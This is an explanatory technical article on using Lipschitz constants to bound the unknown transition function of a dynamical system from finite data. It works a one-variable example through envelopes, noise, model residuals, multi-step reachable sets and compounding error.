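# Using Lipschitz bounds to predict unknown dynamics beyond the observed data and guarantee safety

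## The problem of unvisited states and the Lipschitz assumption

Lipschitz-based prediction is a technique from control engineering and machine learning for reasoning about a system whose equations are unknown. A learner (a person or a program) has a finite record of how the system moved from certain states and must choose a safe action in a state outside that record. The learner assumes a limit on how sharply the system's response can change between neighbouring states. Together, the record and the limit restrict what can happen next, and an action is safe if even the worst remaining possibility is harmless. *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* (Milanese and Novara, 2004) explicitly introduced the approach and made it popular in system identification, the branch of control that builds models from measurements, though *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn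 and colleagues, 2024) points to a similar method from 1995.

The usual setting is a system that moves in discrete steps. At each step it has a state x, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds or temperatures, and it receives an action u. The next state is

x' = f(x, u),

where f is the *transition function*. The learner does not know f. It has a finite set of observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and it has a set of forbidden states to keep out of, for instance every position in which a robot arm touches an obstacle. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, start from this setting to plan motions for a quadrotor and a seven-jointed arm. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, start from it to compute regions that a system need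 never leave. Other authors work in continuous time, where f gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state, and much the same reasoning applies.

Suppose a system has one state variable and no action, so its next state is x' = f(x). The learner has observed two transitions without measurement error, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.9. States above 1 are forbidden. The system is at 0.5, and its true transition function is f(x) = 0.9x, so it will move safely to 0.45, then to 0.405, and on towards 0. The learner has only the two observations and the assumption that f has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1.2, which means that the difference between f at any two states is at most 1.2 times the distance between those states.

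### Why data alone are not enough

The two observations fit the straight line 0.9x. They fit every one of the functions

f(x) = 0.9x + c·sin(πx)

just as well, whatever the number c, because the sine term is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the sine equals 1, so the next state is 0.45 + c. With c = 0 the system moves to 0.45. With c = 1 it moves to 1.45, which is forbidden, and since c can be any number, the two observations are compatible with any next state whatever. A third observation at 0.5 would settle the matter for 0.5 and leave it open for 0.25. The trick works against a thousand observations too: take any function that fits them and add another that is zero at all thousand inputs and arbitrary everywhere else.

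Milanese and Novara conclude more generally that infinitely many functions agree with any finite set of measurements, even exact ones, so no fitting method can have a guaranteed error bound without assumptions about f and the measurement noise. This also applies to neural networks. A network trained on the two observations will output a number for x = 0.5, but that number depends on the network's architecture and training procedure as well as on the data.

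Engineers commonly assume that f has a particular form, such as a linear function, a polynomial, or a neural network of a certain size, and fit its parameters. Milanese and Novara object that the search for the right form can take a long time and still ends in an approximation, whose effect on the error is hard to evaluate. They assume only that f does not vary too fast. *Datatic* control describes a system by recorded transitions instead of a model, and *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) calls some continuity assumption "inevitable" in this setting because the record covers only finitely many points. But continuity alone is too weak. Every function in the sine family is continuous, and even smooth, yet the family allows any next state at 0.5, so the learner also needs a numerical bound on how fast f can vary.

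Statisticians face the same problem when they predict outcomes for inputs outside the range of their data. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) addresses it by assuming that the function behaves no more extremely outside that range than inside it, so the function's behavior inside the range determines the limit. A Lipschitz assumption specifies the limit directly and applies between observations as well as beyond them.

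### The Lipschitz constant

Fix a region Z of state–action pairs and a norm ‖·‖, that is, a way of measuring distance. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f over Z if

‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ L·‖z₁ − z₂‖ for every two points z₁ and z₂ in Z,

where z stands for a state and an action together. Two inputs a distance d apart then have outputs at most L·d apart. The norm is usually the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared differences. For a function of one variable the condition has a simple picture: draw a straight line through any two points of the graph, and its slope lies between −L and L.

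If L is a Lipschitz constant, so is every larger number, and the learner does not need the smallest one. Strong and colleagues, for instance, require a known constant, but it need not be tight. In the example the smallest constant is 0.9, so the assumed 1.2 is valid, though a third larger than necessary. The steepest slope in the sine family is 0.9 + π|c|, so L = 1.2 rules out every member with |c| above about 0.095, including the one that sent the system to 1.45. Functions of other shapes remain possible, so the sine family does not give the worst case.

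A Lipschitz constant is defined for a particular region. The function x² has the constant 20 on the interval from −10 to 10, but it has no constant on the whole line because its slope grows without limit. Knuth and colleagues warn, in an illustration of their method, that the Lipschitz constant of a learned model's error can be larger outside the interval they consider. In the running example, the learner assumes a constant of 1.2 for the whole line.

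For a differentiable function, a Lipschitz constant amounts to a limit on the derivative. Milanese and Novara state their assumption in this form, as a bound on the Euclidean length of the gradient, and use the mean value theorem to turn it into a statement about distances. Between any two points there is a third at which the gradient accounts exactly for the change in f, so the change cannot exceed the largest gradient times the distance. (The region has to contain the straight line between the two points.)

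With several state variables, the gradient becomes a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The counterpart of the gradient's magnitude is the Jacobian's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a maximum norm of 2.42 over a grid of states and actions, for a two-variable test system that the researchers generated themselves. The paper rightly calls this an estimate and not a certified bound, since the function may be steeper between the grid points.

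A function can have a Lipschitz constant without being differentiable everywhere. For example, |x| has a kink at 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Lipschitz assumption therefore allows the kink that appears when a motor reaches its maximum torque and stays there, but it fails when the dynamics jump. If a walking robot's foot just clears a step in one state and catches it in an almost identical one, the two next states may be far apart, and no finite L holds across the jump.

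Physically, L limits how sensitive the system is. One of Milanese and Novara's test cases is a water heater, with the water temperature and heating-element voltage recorded every three seconds. A Lipschitz assumption for the heater limits how many degrees one extra volt can add to a later reading. For a car, it might limit how much turning the steering wheel one degree further can change the heading a moment later. Engineers often have grounds for a value of L before they run any experiment. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, name physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as sources, and add that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. Strong, Surya and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control*, argue that finding the constant takes far less modelling effort than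 identifying f.

### Units and scaling

L has units of output per unit of input, such as degrees per volt for the heater's response to its voltage. When the input and output share a unit, as in the running example, L has no units. Real states usually mix units, so the Euclidean norm combines quantities such as metres and metres per second, and the value of L depends on which units the engineer chose.

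The smallest valid Lipschitz constant L can change with the units of the state variables, even when the motion is the same. Suppose a trolley rolls at constant speed and is observed every 0.1 seconds, so its position p and velocity v follow p' = p + 0.1v and v' = v. With p in metres and v in metres per second, the smallest constant is about 1.05. If p is in millimetres and v is still in metres per second, the position equation becomes p' = p + 100v and the smallest constant is about 100. Because L applies to every direction, a learner using the larger constant must allow for a one-millimetre difference in position to have a hundred times its real effect.

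Choosing the scale of the inputs deliberately solves this problem. Milanese and Novara estimate the largest partial derivative with respect to each input, then multiply the input by this estimate and a common factor so that all inputs have a comparable influence on the output. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* uses separate constants for state and action, which also helps because an action such as a voltage then doesn't need to share a scale with a state such as a temperature.

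### Between the observations, beside them and far away

The data can restrict the dynamics much more at some unvisited states than at others. In the example, 0.5 lies between the two observations, 1.1 lies just outside them, and 100 is far away. Under the Lipschitz inequality, these points differ only in their distances from the observations. The further a point is from an observation, the wider the range of values that observation allows there. The point 0.5 is half a unit from each observation, while 1.1 is only 0.1 away from the observation at 1, which provides nearly all the restriction there.

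Neither observation is much use for predicting the function's value at 100. The true function 0.9x and the function 0.91x − 0.01x² both pass through the two observations, and they differ by at most 0.0025 between those points. At 1.1 they differ by about 0.001, but at 100 the true function gives 90 and the other gives −9. Both have slopes of magnitude at most 1.2 from 0 to 100, so the learner's assumption, applied to that range, excludes neither.

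The assumed Lipschitz constant L may also fail to hold far from the data. An engineer who derived L from a wing's behaviour at ordinary airspeeds has little reason to trust it at twice the speed, where the air may act on the wing differently. Knuth and colleagues restrict their plans to a domain made of balls around training points and estimate the constant only for that domain.

With many state variables, a new state will rarely lie between old ones in every coordinate. Its distance to the nearest observations is still well defined, and the Lipschitz inequality uses that distance.

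### Guarantees with and without a probability

A safety guarantee based on L is conditional. If f has the Lipschitz constant L over the region and the measurement errors stay within an assumed limit, the system will not enter a forbidden state. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* calls this type of guarantee deterministic, meaning that it "always holds and not only with high probability". The paper studies a related problem, in which an algorithm tunes a controller and must never try a setting whose performance falls below a threshold.

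Other methods give probabilistic guarantees, whose meaning depends on what the method treats as random. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the scenario approach, which uses randomly sampled transitions to bound the chance of a violation in a new situation. The bound is a stated tolerance, and it holds with a stated confidence. The probability comes from the sampling, so it remains even when the system itself is deterministic. A learner who has a valid L and samples every cell of a grid gets a deterministic guarantee. If the learner has L but samples at random, the guarantee no longer needs a tolerance but still holds only with a stated confidence.

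The safety guarantee of Knuth and colleagues is probabilistic because they estimate three Lipschitz constants from random samples. Each estimate is large enough with probability ρ, and the guarantee holds with probability at least ρ³, which is about 86 percent for ρ = 0.95. Oh and colleagues instead model the transition function itself as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They compute a set of states that is safe with probability at least 1 − Δ given the data, for any Δ the user picks.

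A deterministic guarantee is stronger than one of 86 percent if its assumptions hold. The only uncertainty is whether L is large enough. If the learner assumes 1.2 and the true system needs 2, there is no guarantee, not even a weaker probabilistic one. A finite set of observations cannot confirm that 1.2 is large enough. Two observations with a slope of more than 1.2 between them would refute it, but the slope between the two in the example is 0.9, which is consistent with it. Milanese and Novara call assumptions "validated" when the data do not contradict them, and they note that future data still may.

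## Bounding the next state from past observations

One observation limits the next state at every other input. Suppose the next state is a single number and the state–action pair z₁ led to y₁, measured without error. At another input z, f(z) can differ from y₁ by at most L times the distance between z and z₁, so the possible next states form an interval centred on y₁.

Measurement error widens the interval. Let e be the *noise bound*, the largest error that the learner assumes any single measurement contains. The true value f(z₁) is then at most y₁ + e, and f(z) is at most L·‖z − z₁‖ above that. Every observation i gives an upper limit of this kind and a matching lower one. Since f(z) must obey them all, the learner keeps the smallest upper limit and the largest lower limit:

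upper(z) = minᵢ (yᵢ + e + L·‖z − zᵢ‖)

lower(z) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − e − L·‖z − zᵢ‖)

The interval from lower(z) to upper(z) is the *envelope* at z, the set of next states that the data and the assumed constant allow.

In the running example, the observations are f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.9, and L is 1.2. The table applies the formula at one state between 0 and 1 and at one state outside that interval.

| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
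|---|---|---|
| Limits from the observation at 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| Limits from the observation at 1 | 0.3 to 1.5 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| Envelope without noise | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| Envelope with e = 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.65 | −0.35 to 2.15 |
| True next state | 0.45 | 1.8 |

From 0.5, the system can move no higher than 0.65 in the next step, even with noise. States above 1 are forbidden, so the learner can now guarantee that this step is safe.

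The learner may also be unsure of the current state. Calliess (2014), in *Conservative decision-making and inference in uncertain dynamical systems*, handles this with the same inequality. If the state could be off by δ, then f could be off by L·δ, so the learner moves both ends of the envelope outwards by that amount. In the example, an uncertainty of 0.05 about the state moves each end by 0.06. If the recorded inputs were uncertain too, the learner would add the same allowance to e for every observation.

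### Between and beyond the observations

Either observation alone leaves an interval 1.2 wide at x = 0.5, but together they leave only 0.3. To see why, suppose observation i sets the upper limit at z and observation j sets the lower one. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the width of the envelope:

width = L·(‖z − zᵢ‖ + ‖z − zⱼ‖) + 2e − (yⱼ − yᵢ).

The sum of the two distances is smallest when z lies on the straight line between zᵢ and zⱼ. The last term, the change in f that the learner observed between zᵢ and zⱼ, reduces the width. At 0.5 the distances add to 1, so the width is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. At 2 the observation at 1 sets both limits, so there is no observed change to subtract, and the width is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4.

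Two observations therefore restrict f most when their outputs differ by nearly as much as L permits. If the second observation had been f(1) = 1.2, the function would have had to climb at its maximum slope from 0 to 1, and the envelope there would have shrunk to a line. If it had been f(1) = 0, the width at 0.5 would have been 1.2, the same as with one observation.

For a single input variable, Calliess derives the full shape of the upper limit between two neighboring observations. It rises from the left observation with slope L to a peak, then falls to the right observation with slope −L. The peak's height is the average of the two outputs plus half of L times the distance between the two inputs. In the example, the peak is 1.05, at x = 0.875. Because this is above 1, the learner cannot certify any state between about 0.83 and 0.92 as safe for the next step, although the true system would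 move from there to 0.825 at most. A third observation between the two would lower the peak.

States above 1 have observations on only one side, and the nearest one, at 1, sets the interval. The upper limit from the observation at 0 is 1.2x, and the limit from the observation at 1 is 0.3 lower at each of these states, so the observation at 0 does not narrow the interval further. The interval widens by 2L for every unit the state moves beyond 1.

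### From an extension theorem to a prediction rule

The formula is older than its use in control. McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, and Hassler Whitney, working independently, studied a function known only on part of a space, where it has Lipschitz constant L. They showed how to extend it to the whole space without increasing L. Petrakis (2018), in *McShane-Whitney Extensions in Constructive Analysis*, reviews the argument. For two known points a and a′ and a new point x, the triangle inequality gives

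f(a) − L·‖x − a‖ ≤ f(a′) + L·‖x − a′‖,

so no lower limit ever exceeds an upper limit, and there is always room for a value at x. McShane and Whitney noticed that taking the highest permitted value at every point gives a valid extension, and so does taking the lowest. Every other extension lies between these two. If the known part of the space is a finite list of exact observations, the two extensions are upper(z) and lower(z) with e = 0.

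*Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (Calliess, 2017) traces the use of such limits for prediction back at least to "the era of 'Russian mathematics'". Milanese and Novara extended the formula to include measurement noise. In numerical analysis, *Programming library liblip for multivariate scattered data interpolation* (Beliakov, 2005) supplied software that predicts the midpoint of the two limits. Calliess later generalised the rule and named the result *kinky inference*, after the kinks that the minimum and maximum leave in the predicted curve. Control engineers mostly use the name *set membership*, and numerical analysts use *Lipschitz interpolation*. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) treats the three names as synonyms.

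### No tighter limits, and no better guarantee than the midpoint

Milanese and Novara prove that the envelope is as narrow as possible under their assumptions. Any method that gives a narrower interval at some input either relies on additional assumptions or excludes a function that could be the true one.

The proof shows that the upper limit, as a function of z, could be the true transition function. Each term yᵢ + e + L·‖z − zᵢ‖ has Lipschitz constant L by the triangle inequality, and so does the minimum of these terms. At an observed input zᵢ, the upper limit is at most yᵢ + e because of that observation's own term, and it is at least yᵢ − e unless the data contradict the assumptions. A system with f = upper could therefore have produced the same data. In the example, this system moves from 0.5 to 0.6, so no valid method can guarantee a next state below 0.6. The same argument works for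 the lower limit, and weighted averages of the two functions reach every value in between.

Milanese and Novara assume that f is differentiable, but the upper limit has kinks. They show that differentiable functions satisfying all the assumptions come arbitrarily close to this limit. In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, Novara calls the generalisation to Lipschitz functions straightforward.

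Their second main result is that the midpoint of the interval is the single prediction with the smallest worst-case error. The true next state at z could be upper(z) or lower(z), so the worst possible error of a prediction p is its distance to the farther end of the interval. The midpoint minimizes this distance, making it half the interval's width. At z = 0.5, the midpoint is 0.45 and the error is at most 0.15.

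Milanese and Novara extend this from one input to a whole region. The upper and lower bounds are both possible transition functions, so any estimate must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. The midpoint function is never further than that from any possible f. This holds whether distance means the largest error in the region or an average error, so the learner need not choose between these measures.

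"Best" here means the best guarantee, and another prediction may be closer to the truth. In the example, the midpoint stays at 0.9 everywhere to the right of 1. At x = 2 its error is 0.9, within the guaranteed bound of 1.2, while a straight line through the two observations would be exactly right. But the line has no guarantee, because f is not known to be straight. For safety, the ends of the interval matter more than the midpoint, because a forbidden state anywhere in the envelope is a possible outcome.

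The guarantee depends on the recorded outputs as well as the positions of the observations. Beliakov gives the best error bound available from the positions alone, which is L times the *covering radius*, the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest observation. On the interval from 0 to 1, the covering radius is 0.5 and the bound is 0.6. If the learner also uses the fact that f rose by 0.9, the largest guaranteed error on that interval falls to 0.15. Milanese and Novara stress this difference. Approximation theorists had usually looked for methods with the best guarantee against the worst function and noise, but on a particular record, some of those methods have guaranteed errors arbitrarily many times larger than the midpoint's.

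### What more data do when measurements are noisy

An observation at one input can narrow the envelope at another input, even one the learner has already measured. Milanese and Novara illustrate this with ten noisy measurements of a sine function, taking L = 1 and e = 0.1. Around five of the ten measured inputs, the envelope's midpoint differs from the measured value because another observation rules out part of the range that the measurement alone would allow.

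Calliess proves that as the observations fill a region more densely, the width of the envelope shrinks to at most 2e. It can shrink further if the errors are random. Huang and colleagues assume independent errors that sometimes come arbitrarily close to +e and sometimes to −e. They prove that the midpoint then converges to f throughout the region, provided the assumed L is large enough. The readings with the largest errors narrow the envelope most. If the error in a reading is almost +e, subtracting e gives almost exactly the true value, so the lower limit nearly touches f. A reading with an error near −e brings the upper limit close to f in the same way. The speed of convergence depends on how often such errors occur.

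Overestimating the noise bound e permanently widens the envelope but does not move its midpoint, because the learner adds e to the upper limit and subtracts it from the lower one. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the errors reach 0.5 but the assumed bound is 0.7, so the envelope can never be narrower than 0.4, however much data the learner collects.

### Testing the assumptions against the data

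The proof that the envelope is tight required data that do not contradict L and e. Milanese and Novara give a test for this. At every observed input, the upper limit must be at least yᵢ − e. Written out for pairs of observations, the condition is

|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L·‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2e for every i and j.

If a pair violates it, no function with constant L could have produced both measurements, and the upper limit falls below the lower one somewhere. Suppose the learner in the example had assumed L = 0.8 and no noise. The observation at 0 would cap f(1) at 0.8, but the learner measured 0.9. At x = 0.5, the upper limit would be 0.4 and the lower limit 0.5, which leaves no possible next state.

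Conversely, if every pair satisfies the condition, some function with constant L fits the data, because the upper limit is itself such a function. Milanese and Novara need a strict inequality to guarantee a differentiable function, but this matters only in borderline cases.

The test checks L and e together because a steep change between two measurements may be real or may be noise. Each noise bound e has a smallest constant L that passes, and Milanese and Novara plot these values as a surface separating the combinations that the data contradict from those they permit. In the example, the smallest constant is 0.9 − 2e. With e = 0.05, L = 0.8 just passes. With e = 0.45, even L = 0 passes, because a function that always equals 0.45 fits both measurements to within the assumed error. The data can therefore rule out values of L and e that are too small together, but can't show which of the remaining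 combinations is correct.

### Functions too steep for a Lipschitz constant

Some continuous systems have no finite L. Water leaves a hole in a tank at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth, and the square root becomes infinitely steep as the depth approaches zero. Calliess covers such cases with *Hölder continuity*, which replaces the Lipschitz condition by

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L·‖z − z′‖ᵖ, with an exponent p between 0 and 1.

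This condition reduces to the Lipschitz condition when p = 1, and the square root satisfies it with p = 1/2 and L = 1. The envelope formula stays the same except that the distance is raised to the power p.

The proofs also carry over. For p up to 1, the distance raised to the power p still obeys the triangle inequality, so it is also a distance. Calliess (2018), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, notes that a Hölder function is a Lipschitz function under this altered distance.

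A smaller Hölder exponent p loosens the bound near the data and tightens it far away. With L = 1 and p = 1/2, the bound is ±0.1 at a distance of 0.01 from an observation, compared with ±0.01 for a Lipschitz constant of 1. At a distance of 4, it is ±2 instead of ±4. The bound still does not allow for jumps, since Hölder functions are continuous.

Kinky inference can also use other prior knowledge. If f cannot be negative, the learner cuts off the part of the envelope below zero. If f repeats with a known period, the learner can use a distance that is zero between states a whole number of periods apart. One observation then restricts f in every later period, including those the system has never visited. Calliess warns that a wrong period can make the predictions far worse.

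### Several state variables

When the state has several variables, the simplest method is to bound each coordinate of f(z) separately. Calliess gives each coordinate j its own constant Lⱼ and noise bound, then applies the scalar formula to each. The resulting intervals form a box, which the learner can compare directly with the forbidden states. A coordinate that changes slowly with z can have a small constant.

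If the learner instead has one constant L for the whole vector, in the Euclidean norm, then f(z) lies within L·‖z − zᵢ‖ + e of yᵢ for every observation i. Each observation therefore gives a ball centred at yᵢ, and f(z) must lie in the intersection of these balls. Applying L to each coordinate separately is also valid, but it replaces each ball with the cube around it. With six state variables, a ball fills only 8 percent of its cube, and the cube's corners are about 2.4 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

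For exact observations, the intersection of balls is the tightest possible bound on the next state, just as the interval is for one output. This follows from Kirszbraun's theorem, which *On the Extension of Lipschitz* (1970) generalises. If distances are Euclidean in both the input and output spaces, a vector-valued function known on part of the input space extends to all of it with the same Lipschitz constant. Every point in the intersection is therefore the next state under some possible f. Such extensions can fail to exist for other distances, and Petrakis describes the question of which spaces allow them as still under active study. The intersection is harder to use than a box, since finding how far it reaches towards an obstacle requires solving a small optimisation problem instead of evaluating a formula.

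### The cost of a query

Computing a box at one input requires measuring the distance to every observation, so the computation time grows in proportion to the number of observations. There is no training step, and the learner can simply add each new observation to the list. Calliess shows that with one input variable, after discarding observations whose limits are redundant, only the two neighbours of the query matter, and a search tree finds them in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of observations. Beliakov achieves the same logarithmic time in several variables by preprocessing the data, but recommends this for at most four variables because the preprocessing then requires too much computation.

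The learner can use only some of the observations, such as the k nearest ones. The limits stay valid, since leaving out an observation can only loosen them. But the nearest observations are not always the most restrictive, because a more distant one with a much lower output may set the upper limit. The nearest-neighbour version that Calliess tests has looser limits than the version that uses every observation, and its prediction jumps where the set of neighbours changes.

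### Starting from a learned model

So far the learner has assumed nothing about f except L and e. Often the learner also has a model g of f, such as a neural network trained on the data or a set of equations from a textbook. It can then apply the Lipschitz condition to the *residual* f − g instead. If g captures most of the behaviour of f, the residual has a much smaller Lipschitz constant than f.

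Knuth and colleagues derive the bound in one step. Let L_r be a Lipschitz constant of the residual and zᵢ a training point at which the learner knows f exactly. Subtract the residual at zᵢ from the residual at z, add it back, and apply the triangle inequality:

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L_r·‖z − zᵢ‖ + ‖f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)‖.

The model's error at a new input is at most its error at a training point zᵢ plus the Lipschitz constant L_r times the distance between the two points. This holds for any training point. The nearest one is the usual choice, but another may give a smaller bound. If the measurements are noisy, the learner uses the measured error at zᵢ and adds the noise bound e.

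In the running example, let g(x) = 0.8x and L_r = 0.2. The model is exact at x = 0 and off by 0.1 at x = 1. At x = 2 it predicts 1.6, with an error of at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the next state is between 1.3 and 1.9. Without a model, the envelope ran from −0.3 to 2.1.

This bound ignores the sign of the training error. Milanese and Novara keep the sign by using the values yᵢ − g(zᵢ) to compute upper and lower bounds on the residual itself, then adding these to the model's prediction. Since the model was 0.1 too low at x = 1, the residual at x = 2 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the next state lies between 1.5 and 1.9. They also check the model by adding the midpoint of the residual's bounds to g. If this correction hardly improves accuracy, the chosen type of model was probably rich enough.

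The improvement depends entirely on L_r, and a small training error does not make L_r small. The model g(x) = 0.9x + 0.5·sin(πx) fits both observations exactly, yet its residual has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.57, larger than the 1.2 assumed for f itself. The learner also cannot get a useful L_r from the Lipschitz constants of f and g alone. Their sum is always a valid bound, but for g(x) = 0.8x it is 2.0, ten times the value used above. A smaller L_r requires separate evidence that f and g change in similar ways.

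For planning, Knuth and colleagues turn the pointwise bound into one number for a whole region. They replace the distance by the covering radius and the training error by its largest value in the region, so that

ε = L_r × covering radius + largest training error.

A one-dimensional example fits a straight line to a curved transition function on the interval from −1 to 2. The residual has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1919, the covering radius is 0.3633 and the largest training error is 0.1161. These give ε ≈ 0.186, so the true next state is within that distance of the model's prediction throughout the interval. The training error accounts for nearly two thirds of the bound, so extra observations could reduce the bound by only about a third unless the model improved.

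## Predicting several steps ahead

The envelope limits the next state when the learner knows the current one. One step later, the learner knows only that the system is somewhere in that envelope. To look further ahead, the learner computes the envelope at every state in the current set and combines the results. Repeating this gives a *reachable set* for each step, which contains every state the system could be in after that many steps. With one state variable, if Sₖ is the set after k steps, then

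Sₖ₊₁ runs from the smallest lower(x) to the largest upper(x), over all x in Sₖ.

The true state cannot leave these sets because, if the current state is in Sₖ, the next state is in the envelope at the current state, and Sₖ₊₁ contains that envelope. If the system takes actions, the learner uses the planned action at each step.

In the running example, the system starts at 0.5, and the learner has f(0) = 0, f(1) = 0.9 and L = 1.2.

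| Steps from 0.5 | Reachable set | True state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.405 |
| 3 | −0.15 to 0.864 | 0.365 |
| 4 | −0.18 to 1.037 | 0.328 |

States above 1 are forbidden, so the learner can certify the first three steps but not the fourth, although the true system decays towards 0. The learner has to check the inside of each set as well as its ends. The lower bound of −0.15 at step three comes from x = 0.125, which lies inside the previous set, while the ends of that set, 0.06 and 0.72, give nothing below −0.072.

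A learner who can recalculate along the way doesn't need such a long forecast. Once the system has moved from 0.5 to 0.45, that transition is a third observation, and a new calculation from 0.45 certifies another 20 steps. *Modeling of Dynamical Systems via Successive Graph Approximations* (2019) also bounds f from the successive states of a trajectory.

### Why repetition overestimates

The true system follows the same function f at every step, but the calculation allows a different function each time. Reaching −0.15 at step three requires f(0.125) = −0.15. To fit the data, f must then fall at its maximum slope between inputs 0 and 0.125, and rise at its maximum slope from there to f(1) = 0.9. With this function, the path from 0.5 is 0.3, 0.06, −0.072. The path never reaches 0.125, so no single function that fits the data with L = 1.2 produces −0.15 at step three. The lowest value such a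 function can produce at that step is about −0.138.

The upper end of the set, by contrast, can be reached. The function f = upper is consistent with the data and L, and it takes the system from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.037. Failure at step four is therefore possible, and a more exact calculation would not rule it out. To do that, the learner needs another observation or a smaller L.

An exact calculation is possible in principle. A path is consistent with a single function if its transitions, added to the recorded ones, pass the pairwise test from the previous section. Testing one path is easy, but finding the extreme paths requires searching over all intermediate states at once, and each further step adds more states.

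With several state variables, the shape used to store the set causes a second kind of overestimate. Suppose a system turns its two-variable state by 45 degrees at every step. It stretches nothing, so L = 1. If the learner stores each set as an upright box, a square box's sides grow by a factor of √2 at every step, and after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. Numerical analysts call this the *wrapping effect*. Ellipsoids have a similar problem. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) compares against a method that gets a box from a Lipschitz bound on each coordinate, then encloses the box in an ellipsoid, which adds states that the bound had excluded.

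### How a model's error grows

A learner with a model g can predict a single path and bound its distance from the true one. Let x̂ₖ be the predicted state after k steps, xₖ the true state and eₖ the distance between them. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L_g and its one-step error is at most ε. Adding and subtracting g(xₖ) gives

eₖ₊₁ = ‖f(xₖ) − g(x̂ₖ)‖ ≤ ‖f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)‖ + ‖g(xₖ) − g(x̂ₖ)‖ ≤ ε + L_g·eₖ.

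Each step adds a new error of up to ε and multiplies the old error by up to L_g. If the prediction starts from the true state, then after k steps

eₖ ≤ ε·(1 + L_g + … + L_gᵏ⁻¹) = ε·(L_gᵏ − 1)/(L_g − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and ten steps, the bound is 2.60 for L_g = 1.2 and 0.45 for L_g = 0.8. For L_g = 1, the bound is kε = 1. An initial uncertainty of δ about the state adds L_gᵏ·δ to the bound.

The one-step bound ε has to hold at the true states, which are unknown in advance. If we instead add and subtract f(x̂ₖ), ε has to hold only at the predicted states, but the Lipschitz constant of f replaces L_g.

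A good model can help greatly. With the model g(x) = 0.8x from the previous section, the learner can certify every step, provided that the residual's assumed Lipschitz constant of 0.2 is valid. The model is exact at 0, so its error between −1 and 1 is at most 0.2. From a starting state of 0.5, the predicted state after k steps is 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ and the accumulated error is at most 1 − 0.8ᵏ. The true state is therefore at most 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ, which is always below 1. It also stays above −1, so the error bound of 0.2 holds at every step.

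Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, call this growth *compounding error*. When a program plans by feeding its model's predictions back into the model, small errors can grow until the plan is useless. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) extended the recursion to systems with random transitions. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The error can be split either way, so their bound uses the smaller of the model's and the true system's Lipschitz constants. They also showed that the bound cannot be improved in general, because the error equals the bound when the true system multiplies the state by K and the model does the same but adds a fixed error at each step.

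Asadi and colleagues then limited the weights of neural-network models for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. They trained a controller inside each model and tested it in the original simulation. An intermediate limit worked best. In terms of the recursion, this may be because a tight limit slows the growth of errors, but a model that is too smooth cannot fit the dynamics, which raises ε. The experiment measured reward, so it supports using smoother models for planning but did not test any safety guarantee. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists Lipschitz constraints among the ways to control compounding error. How much they help depends on the Lipschitz constant, because the error bound grows in proportion to the number of steps when the constant is 1 and exponentially when it is larger.

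In continuous time, f and g give velocities, so ε is an error in velocity and L_g has units of one over time. The recursion becomes de/dt ≤ L_g·e + ε, and its solution is

e(t) ≤ ε·(exp(L_g·t) − 1)/L_g.

With L_g = 1 per second and ε = 0.1 per second, the bound reaches 1.91 after three seconds. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (2020) computes continuous-time reachable sets without a fitted model. Lipschitz bounds and data from a trajectory give a range of possible velocities at every state. The method uses Taylor expansions and interval arithmetic to enclose every path whose velocity stays within that range.

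### Contraction and feedback

Errors stop growing if the system *contracts*, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other. In discrete time, L_g < 1 guarantees contraction. The error bound from the recursion then levels off at ε/(1 − L_g), which is 0.5 for the example with ε = 0.1 and L_g = 0.8.

In continuous time, the learner cannot tell from a Lipschitz constant whether a system is contracting. The systems dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −x both have Lipschitz constant 1, but trajectories separate in the first and converge in the second. The learner needs a rate whose sign indicates whether distances grow or shrink. If distances shrink at rate λ, the error satisfies de/dt ≤ −λ·e + ε and never exceeds ε/λ. With λ = 1 per second and the same ε as before, the bound stays below 0.1 instead of reaching 1.91.

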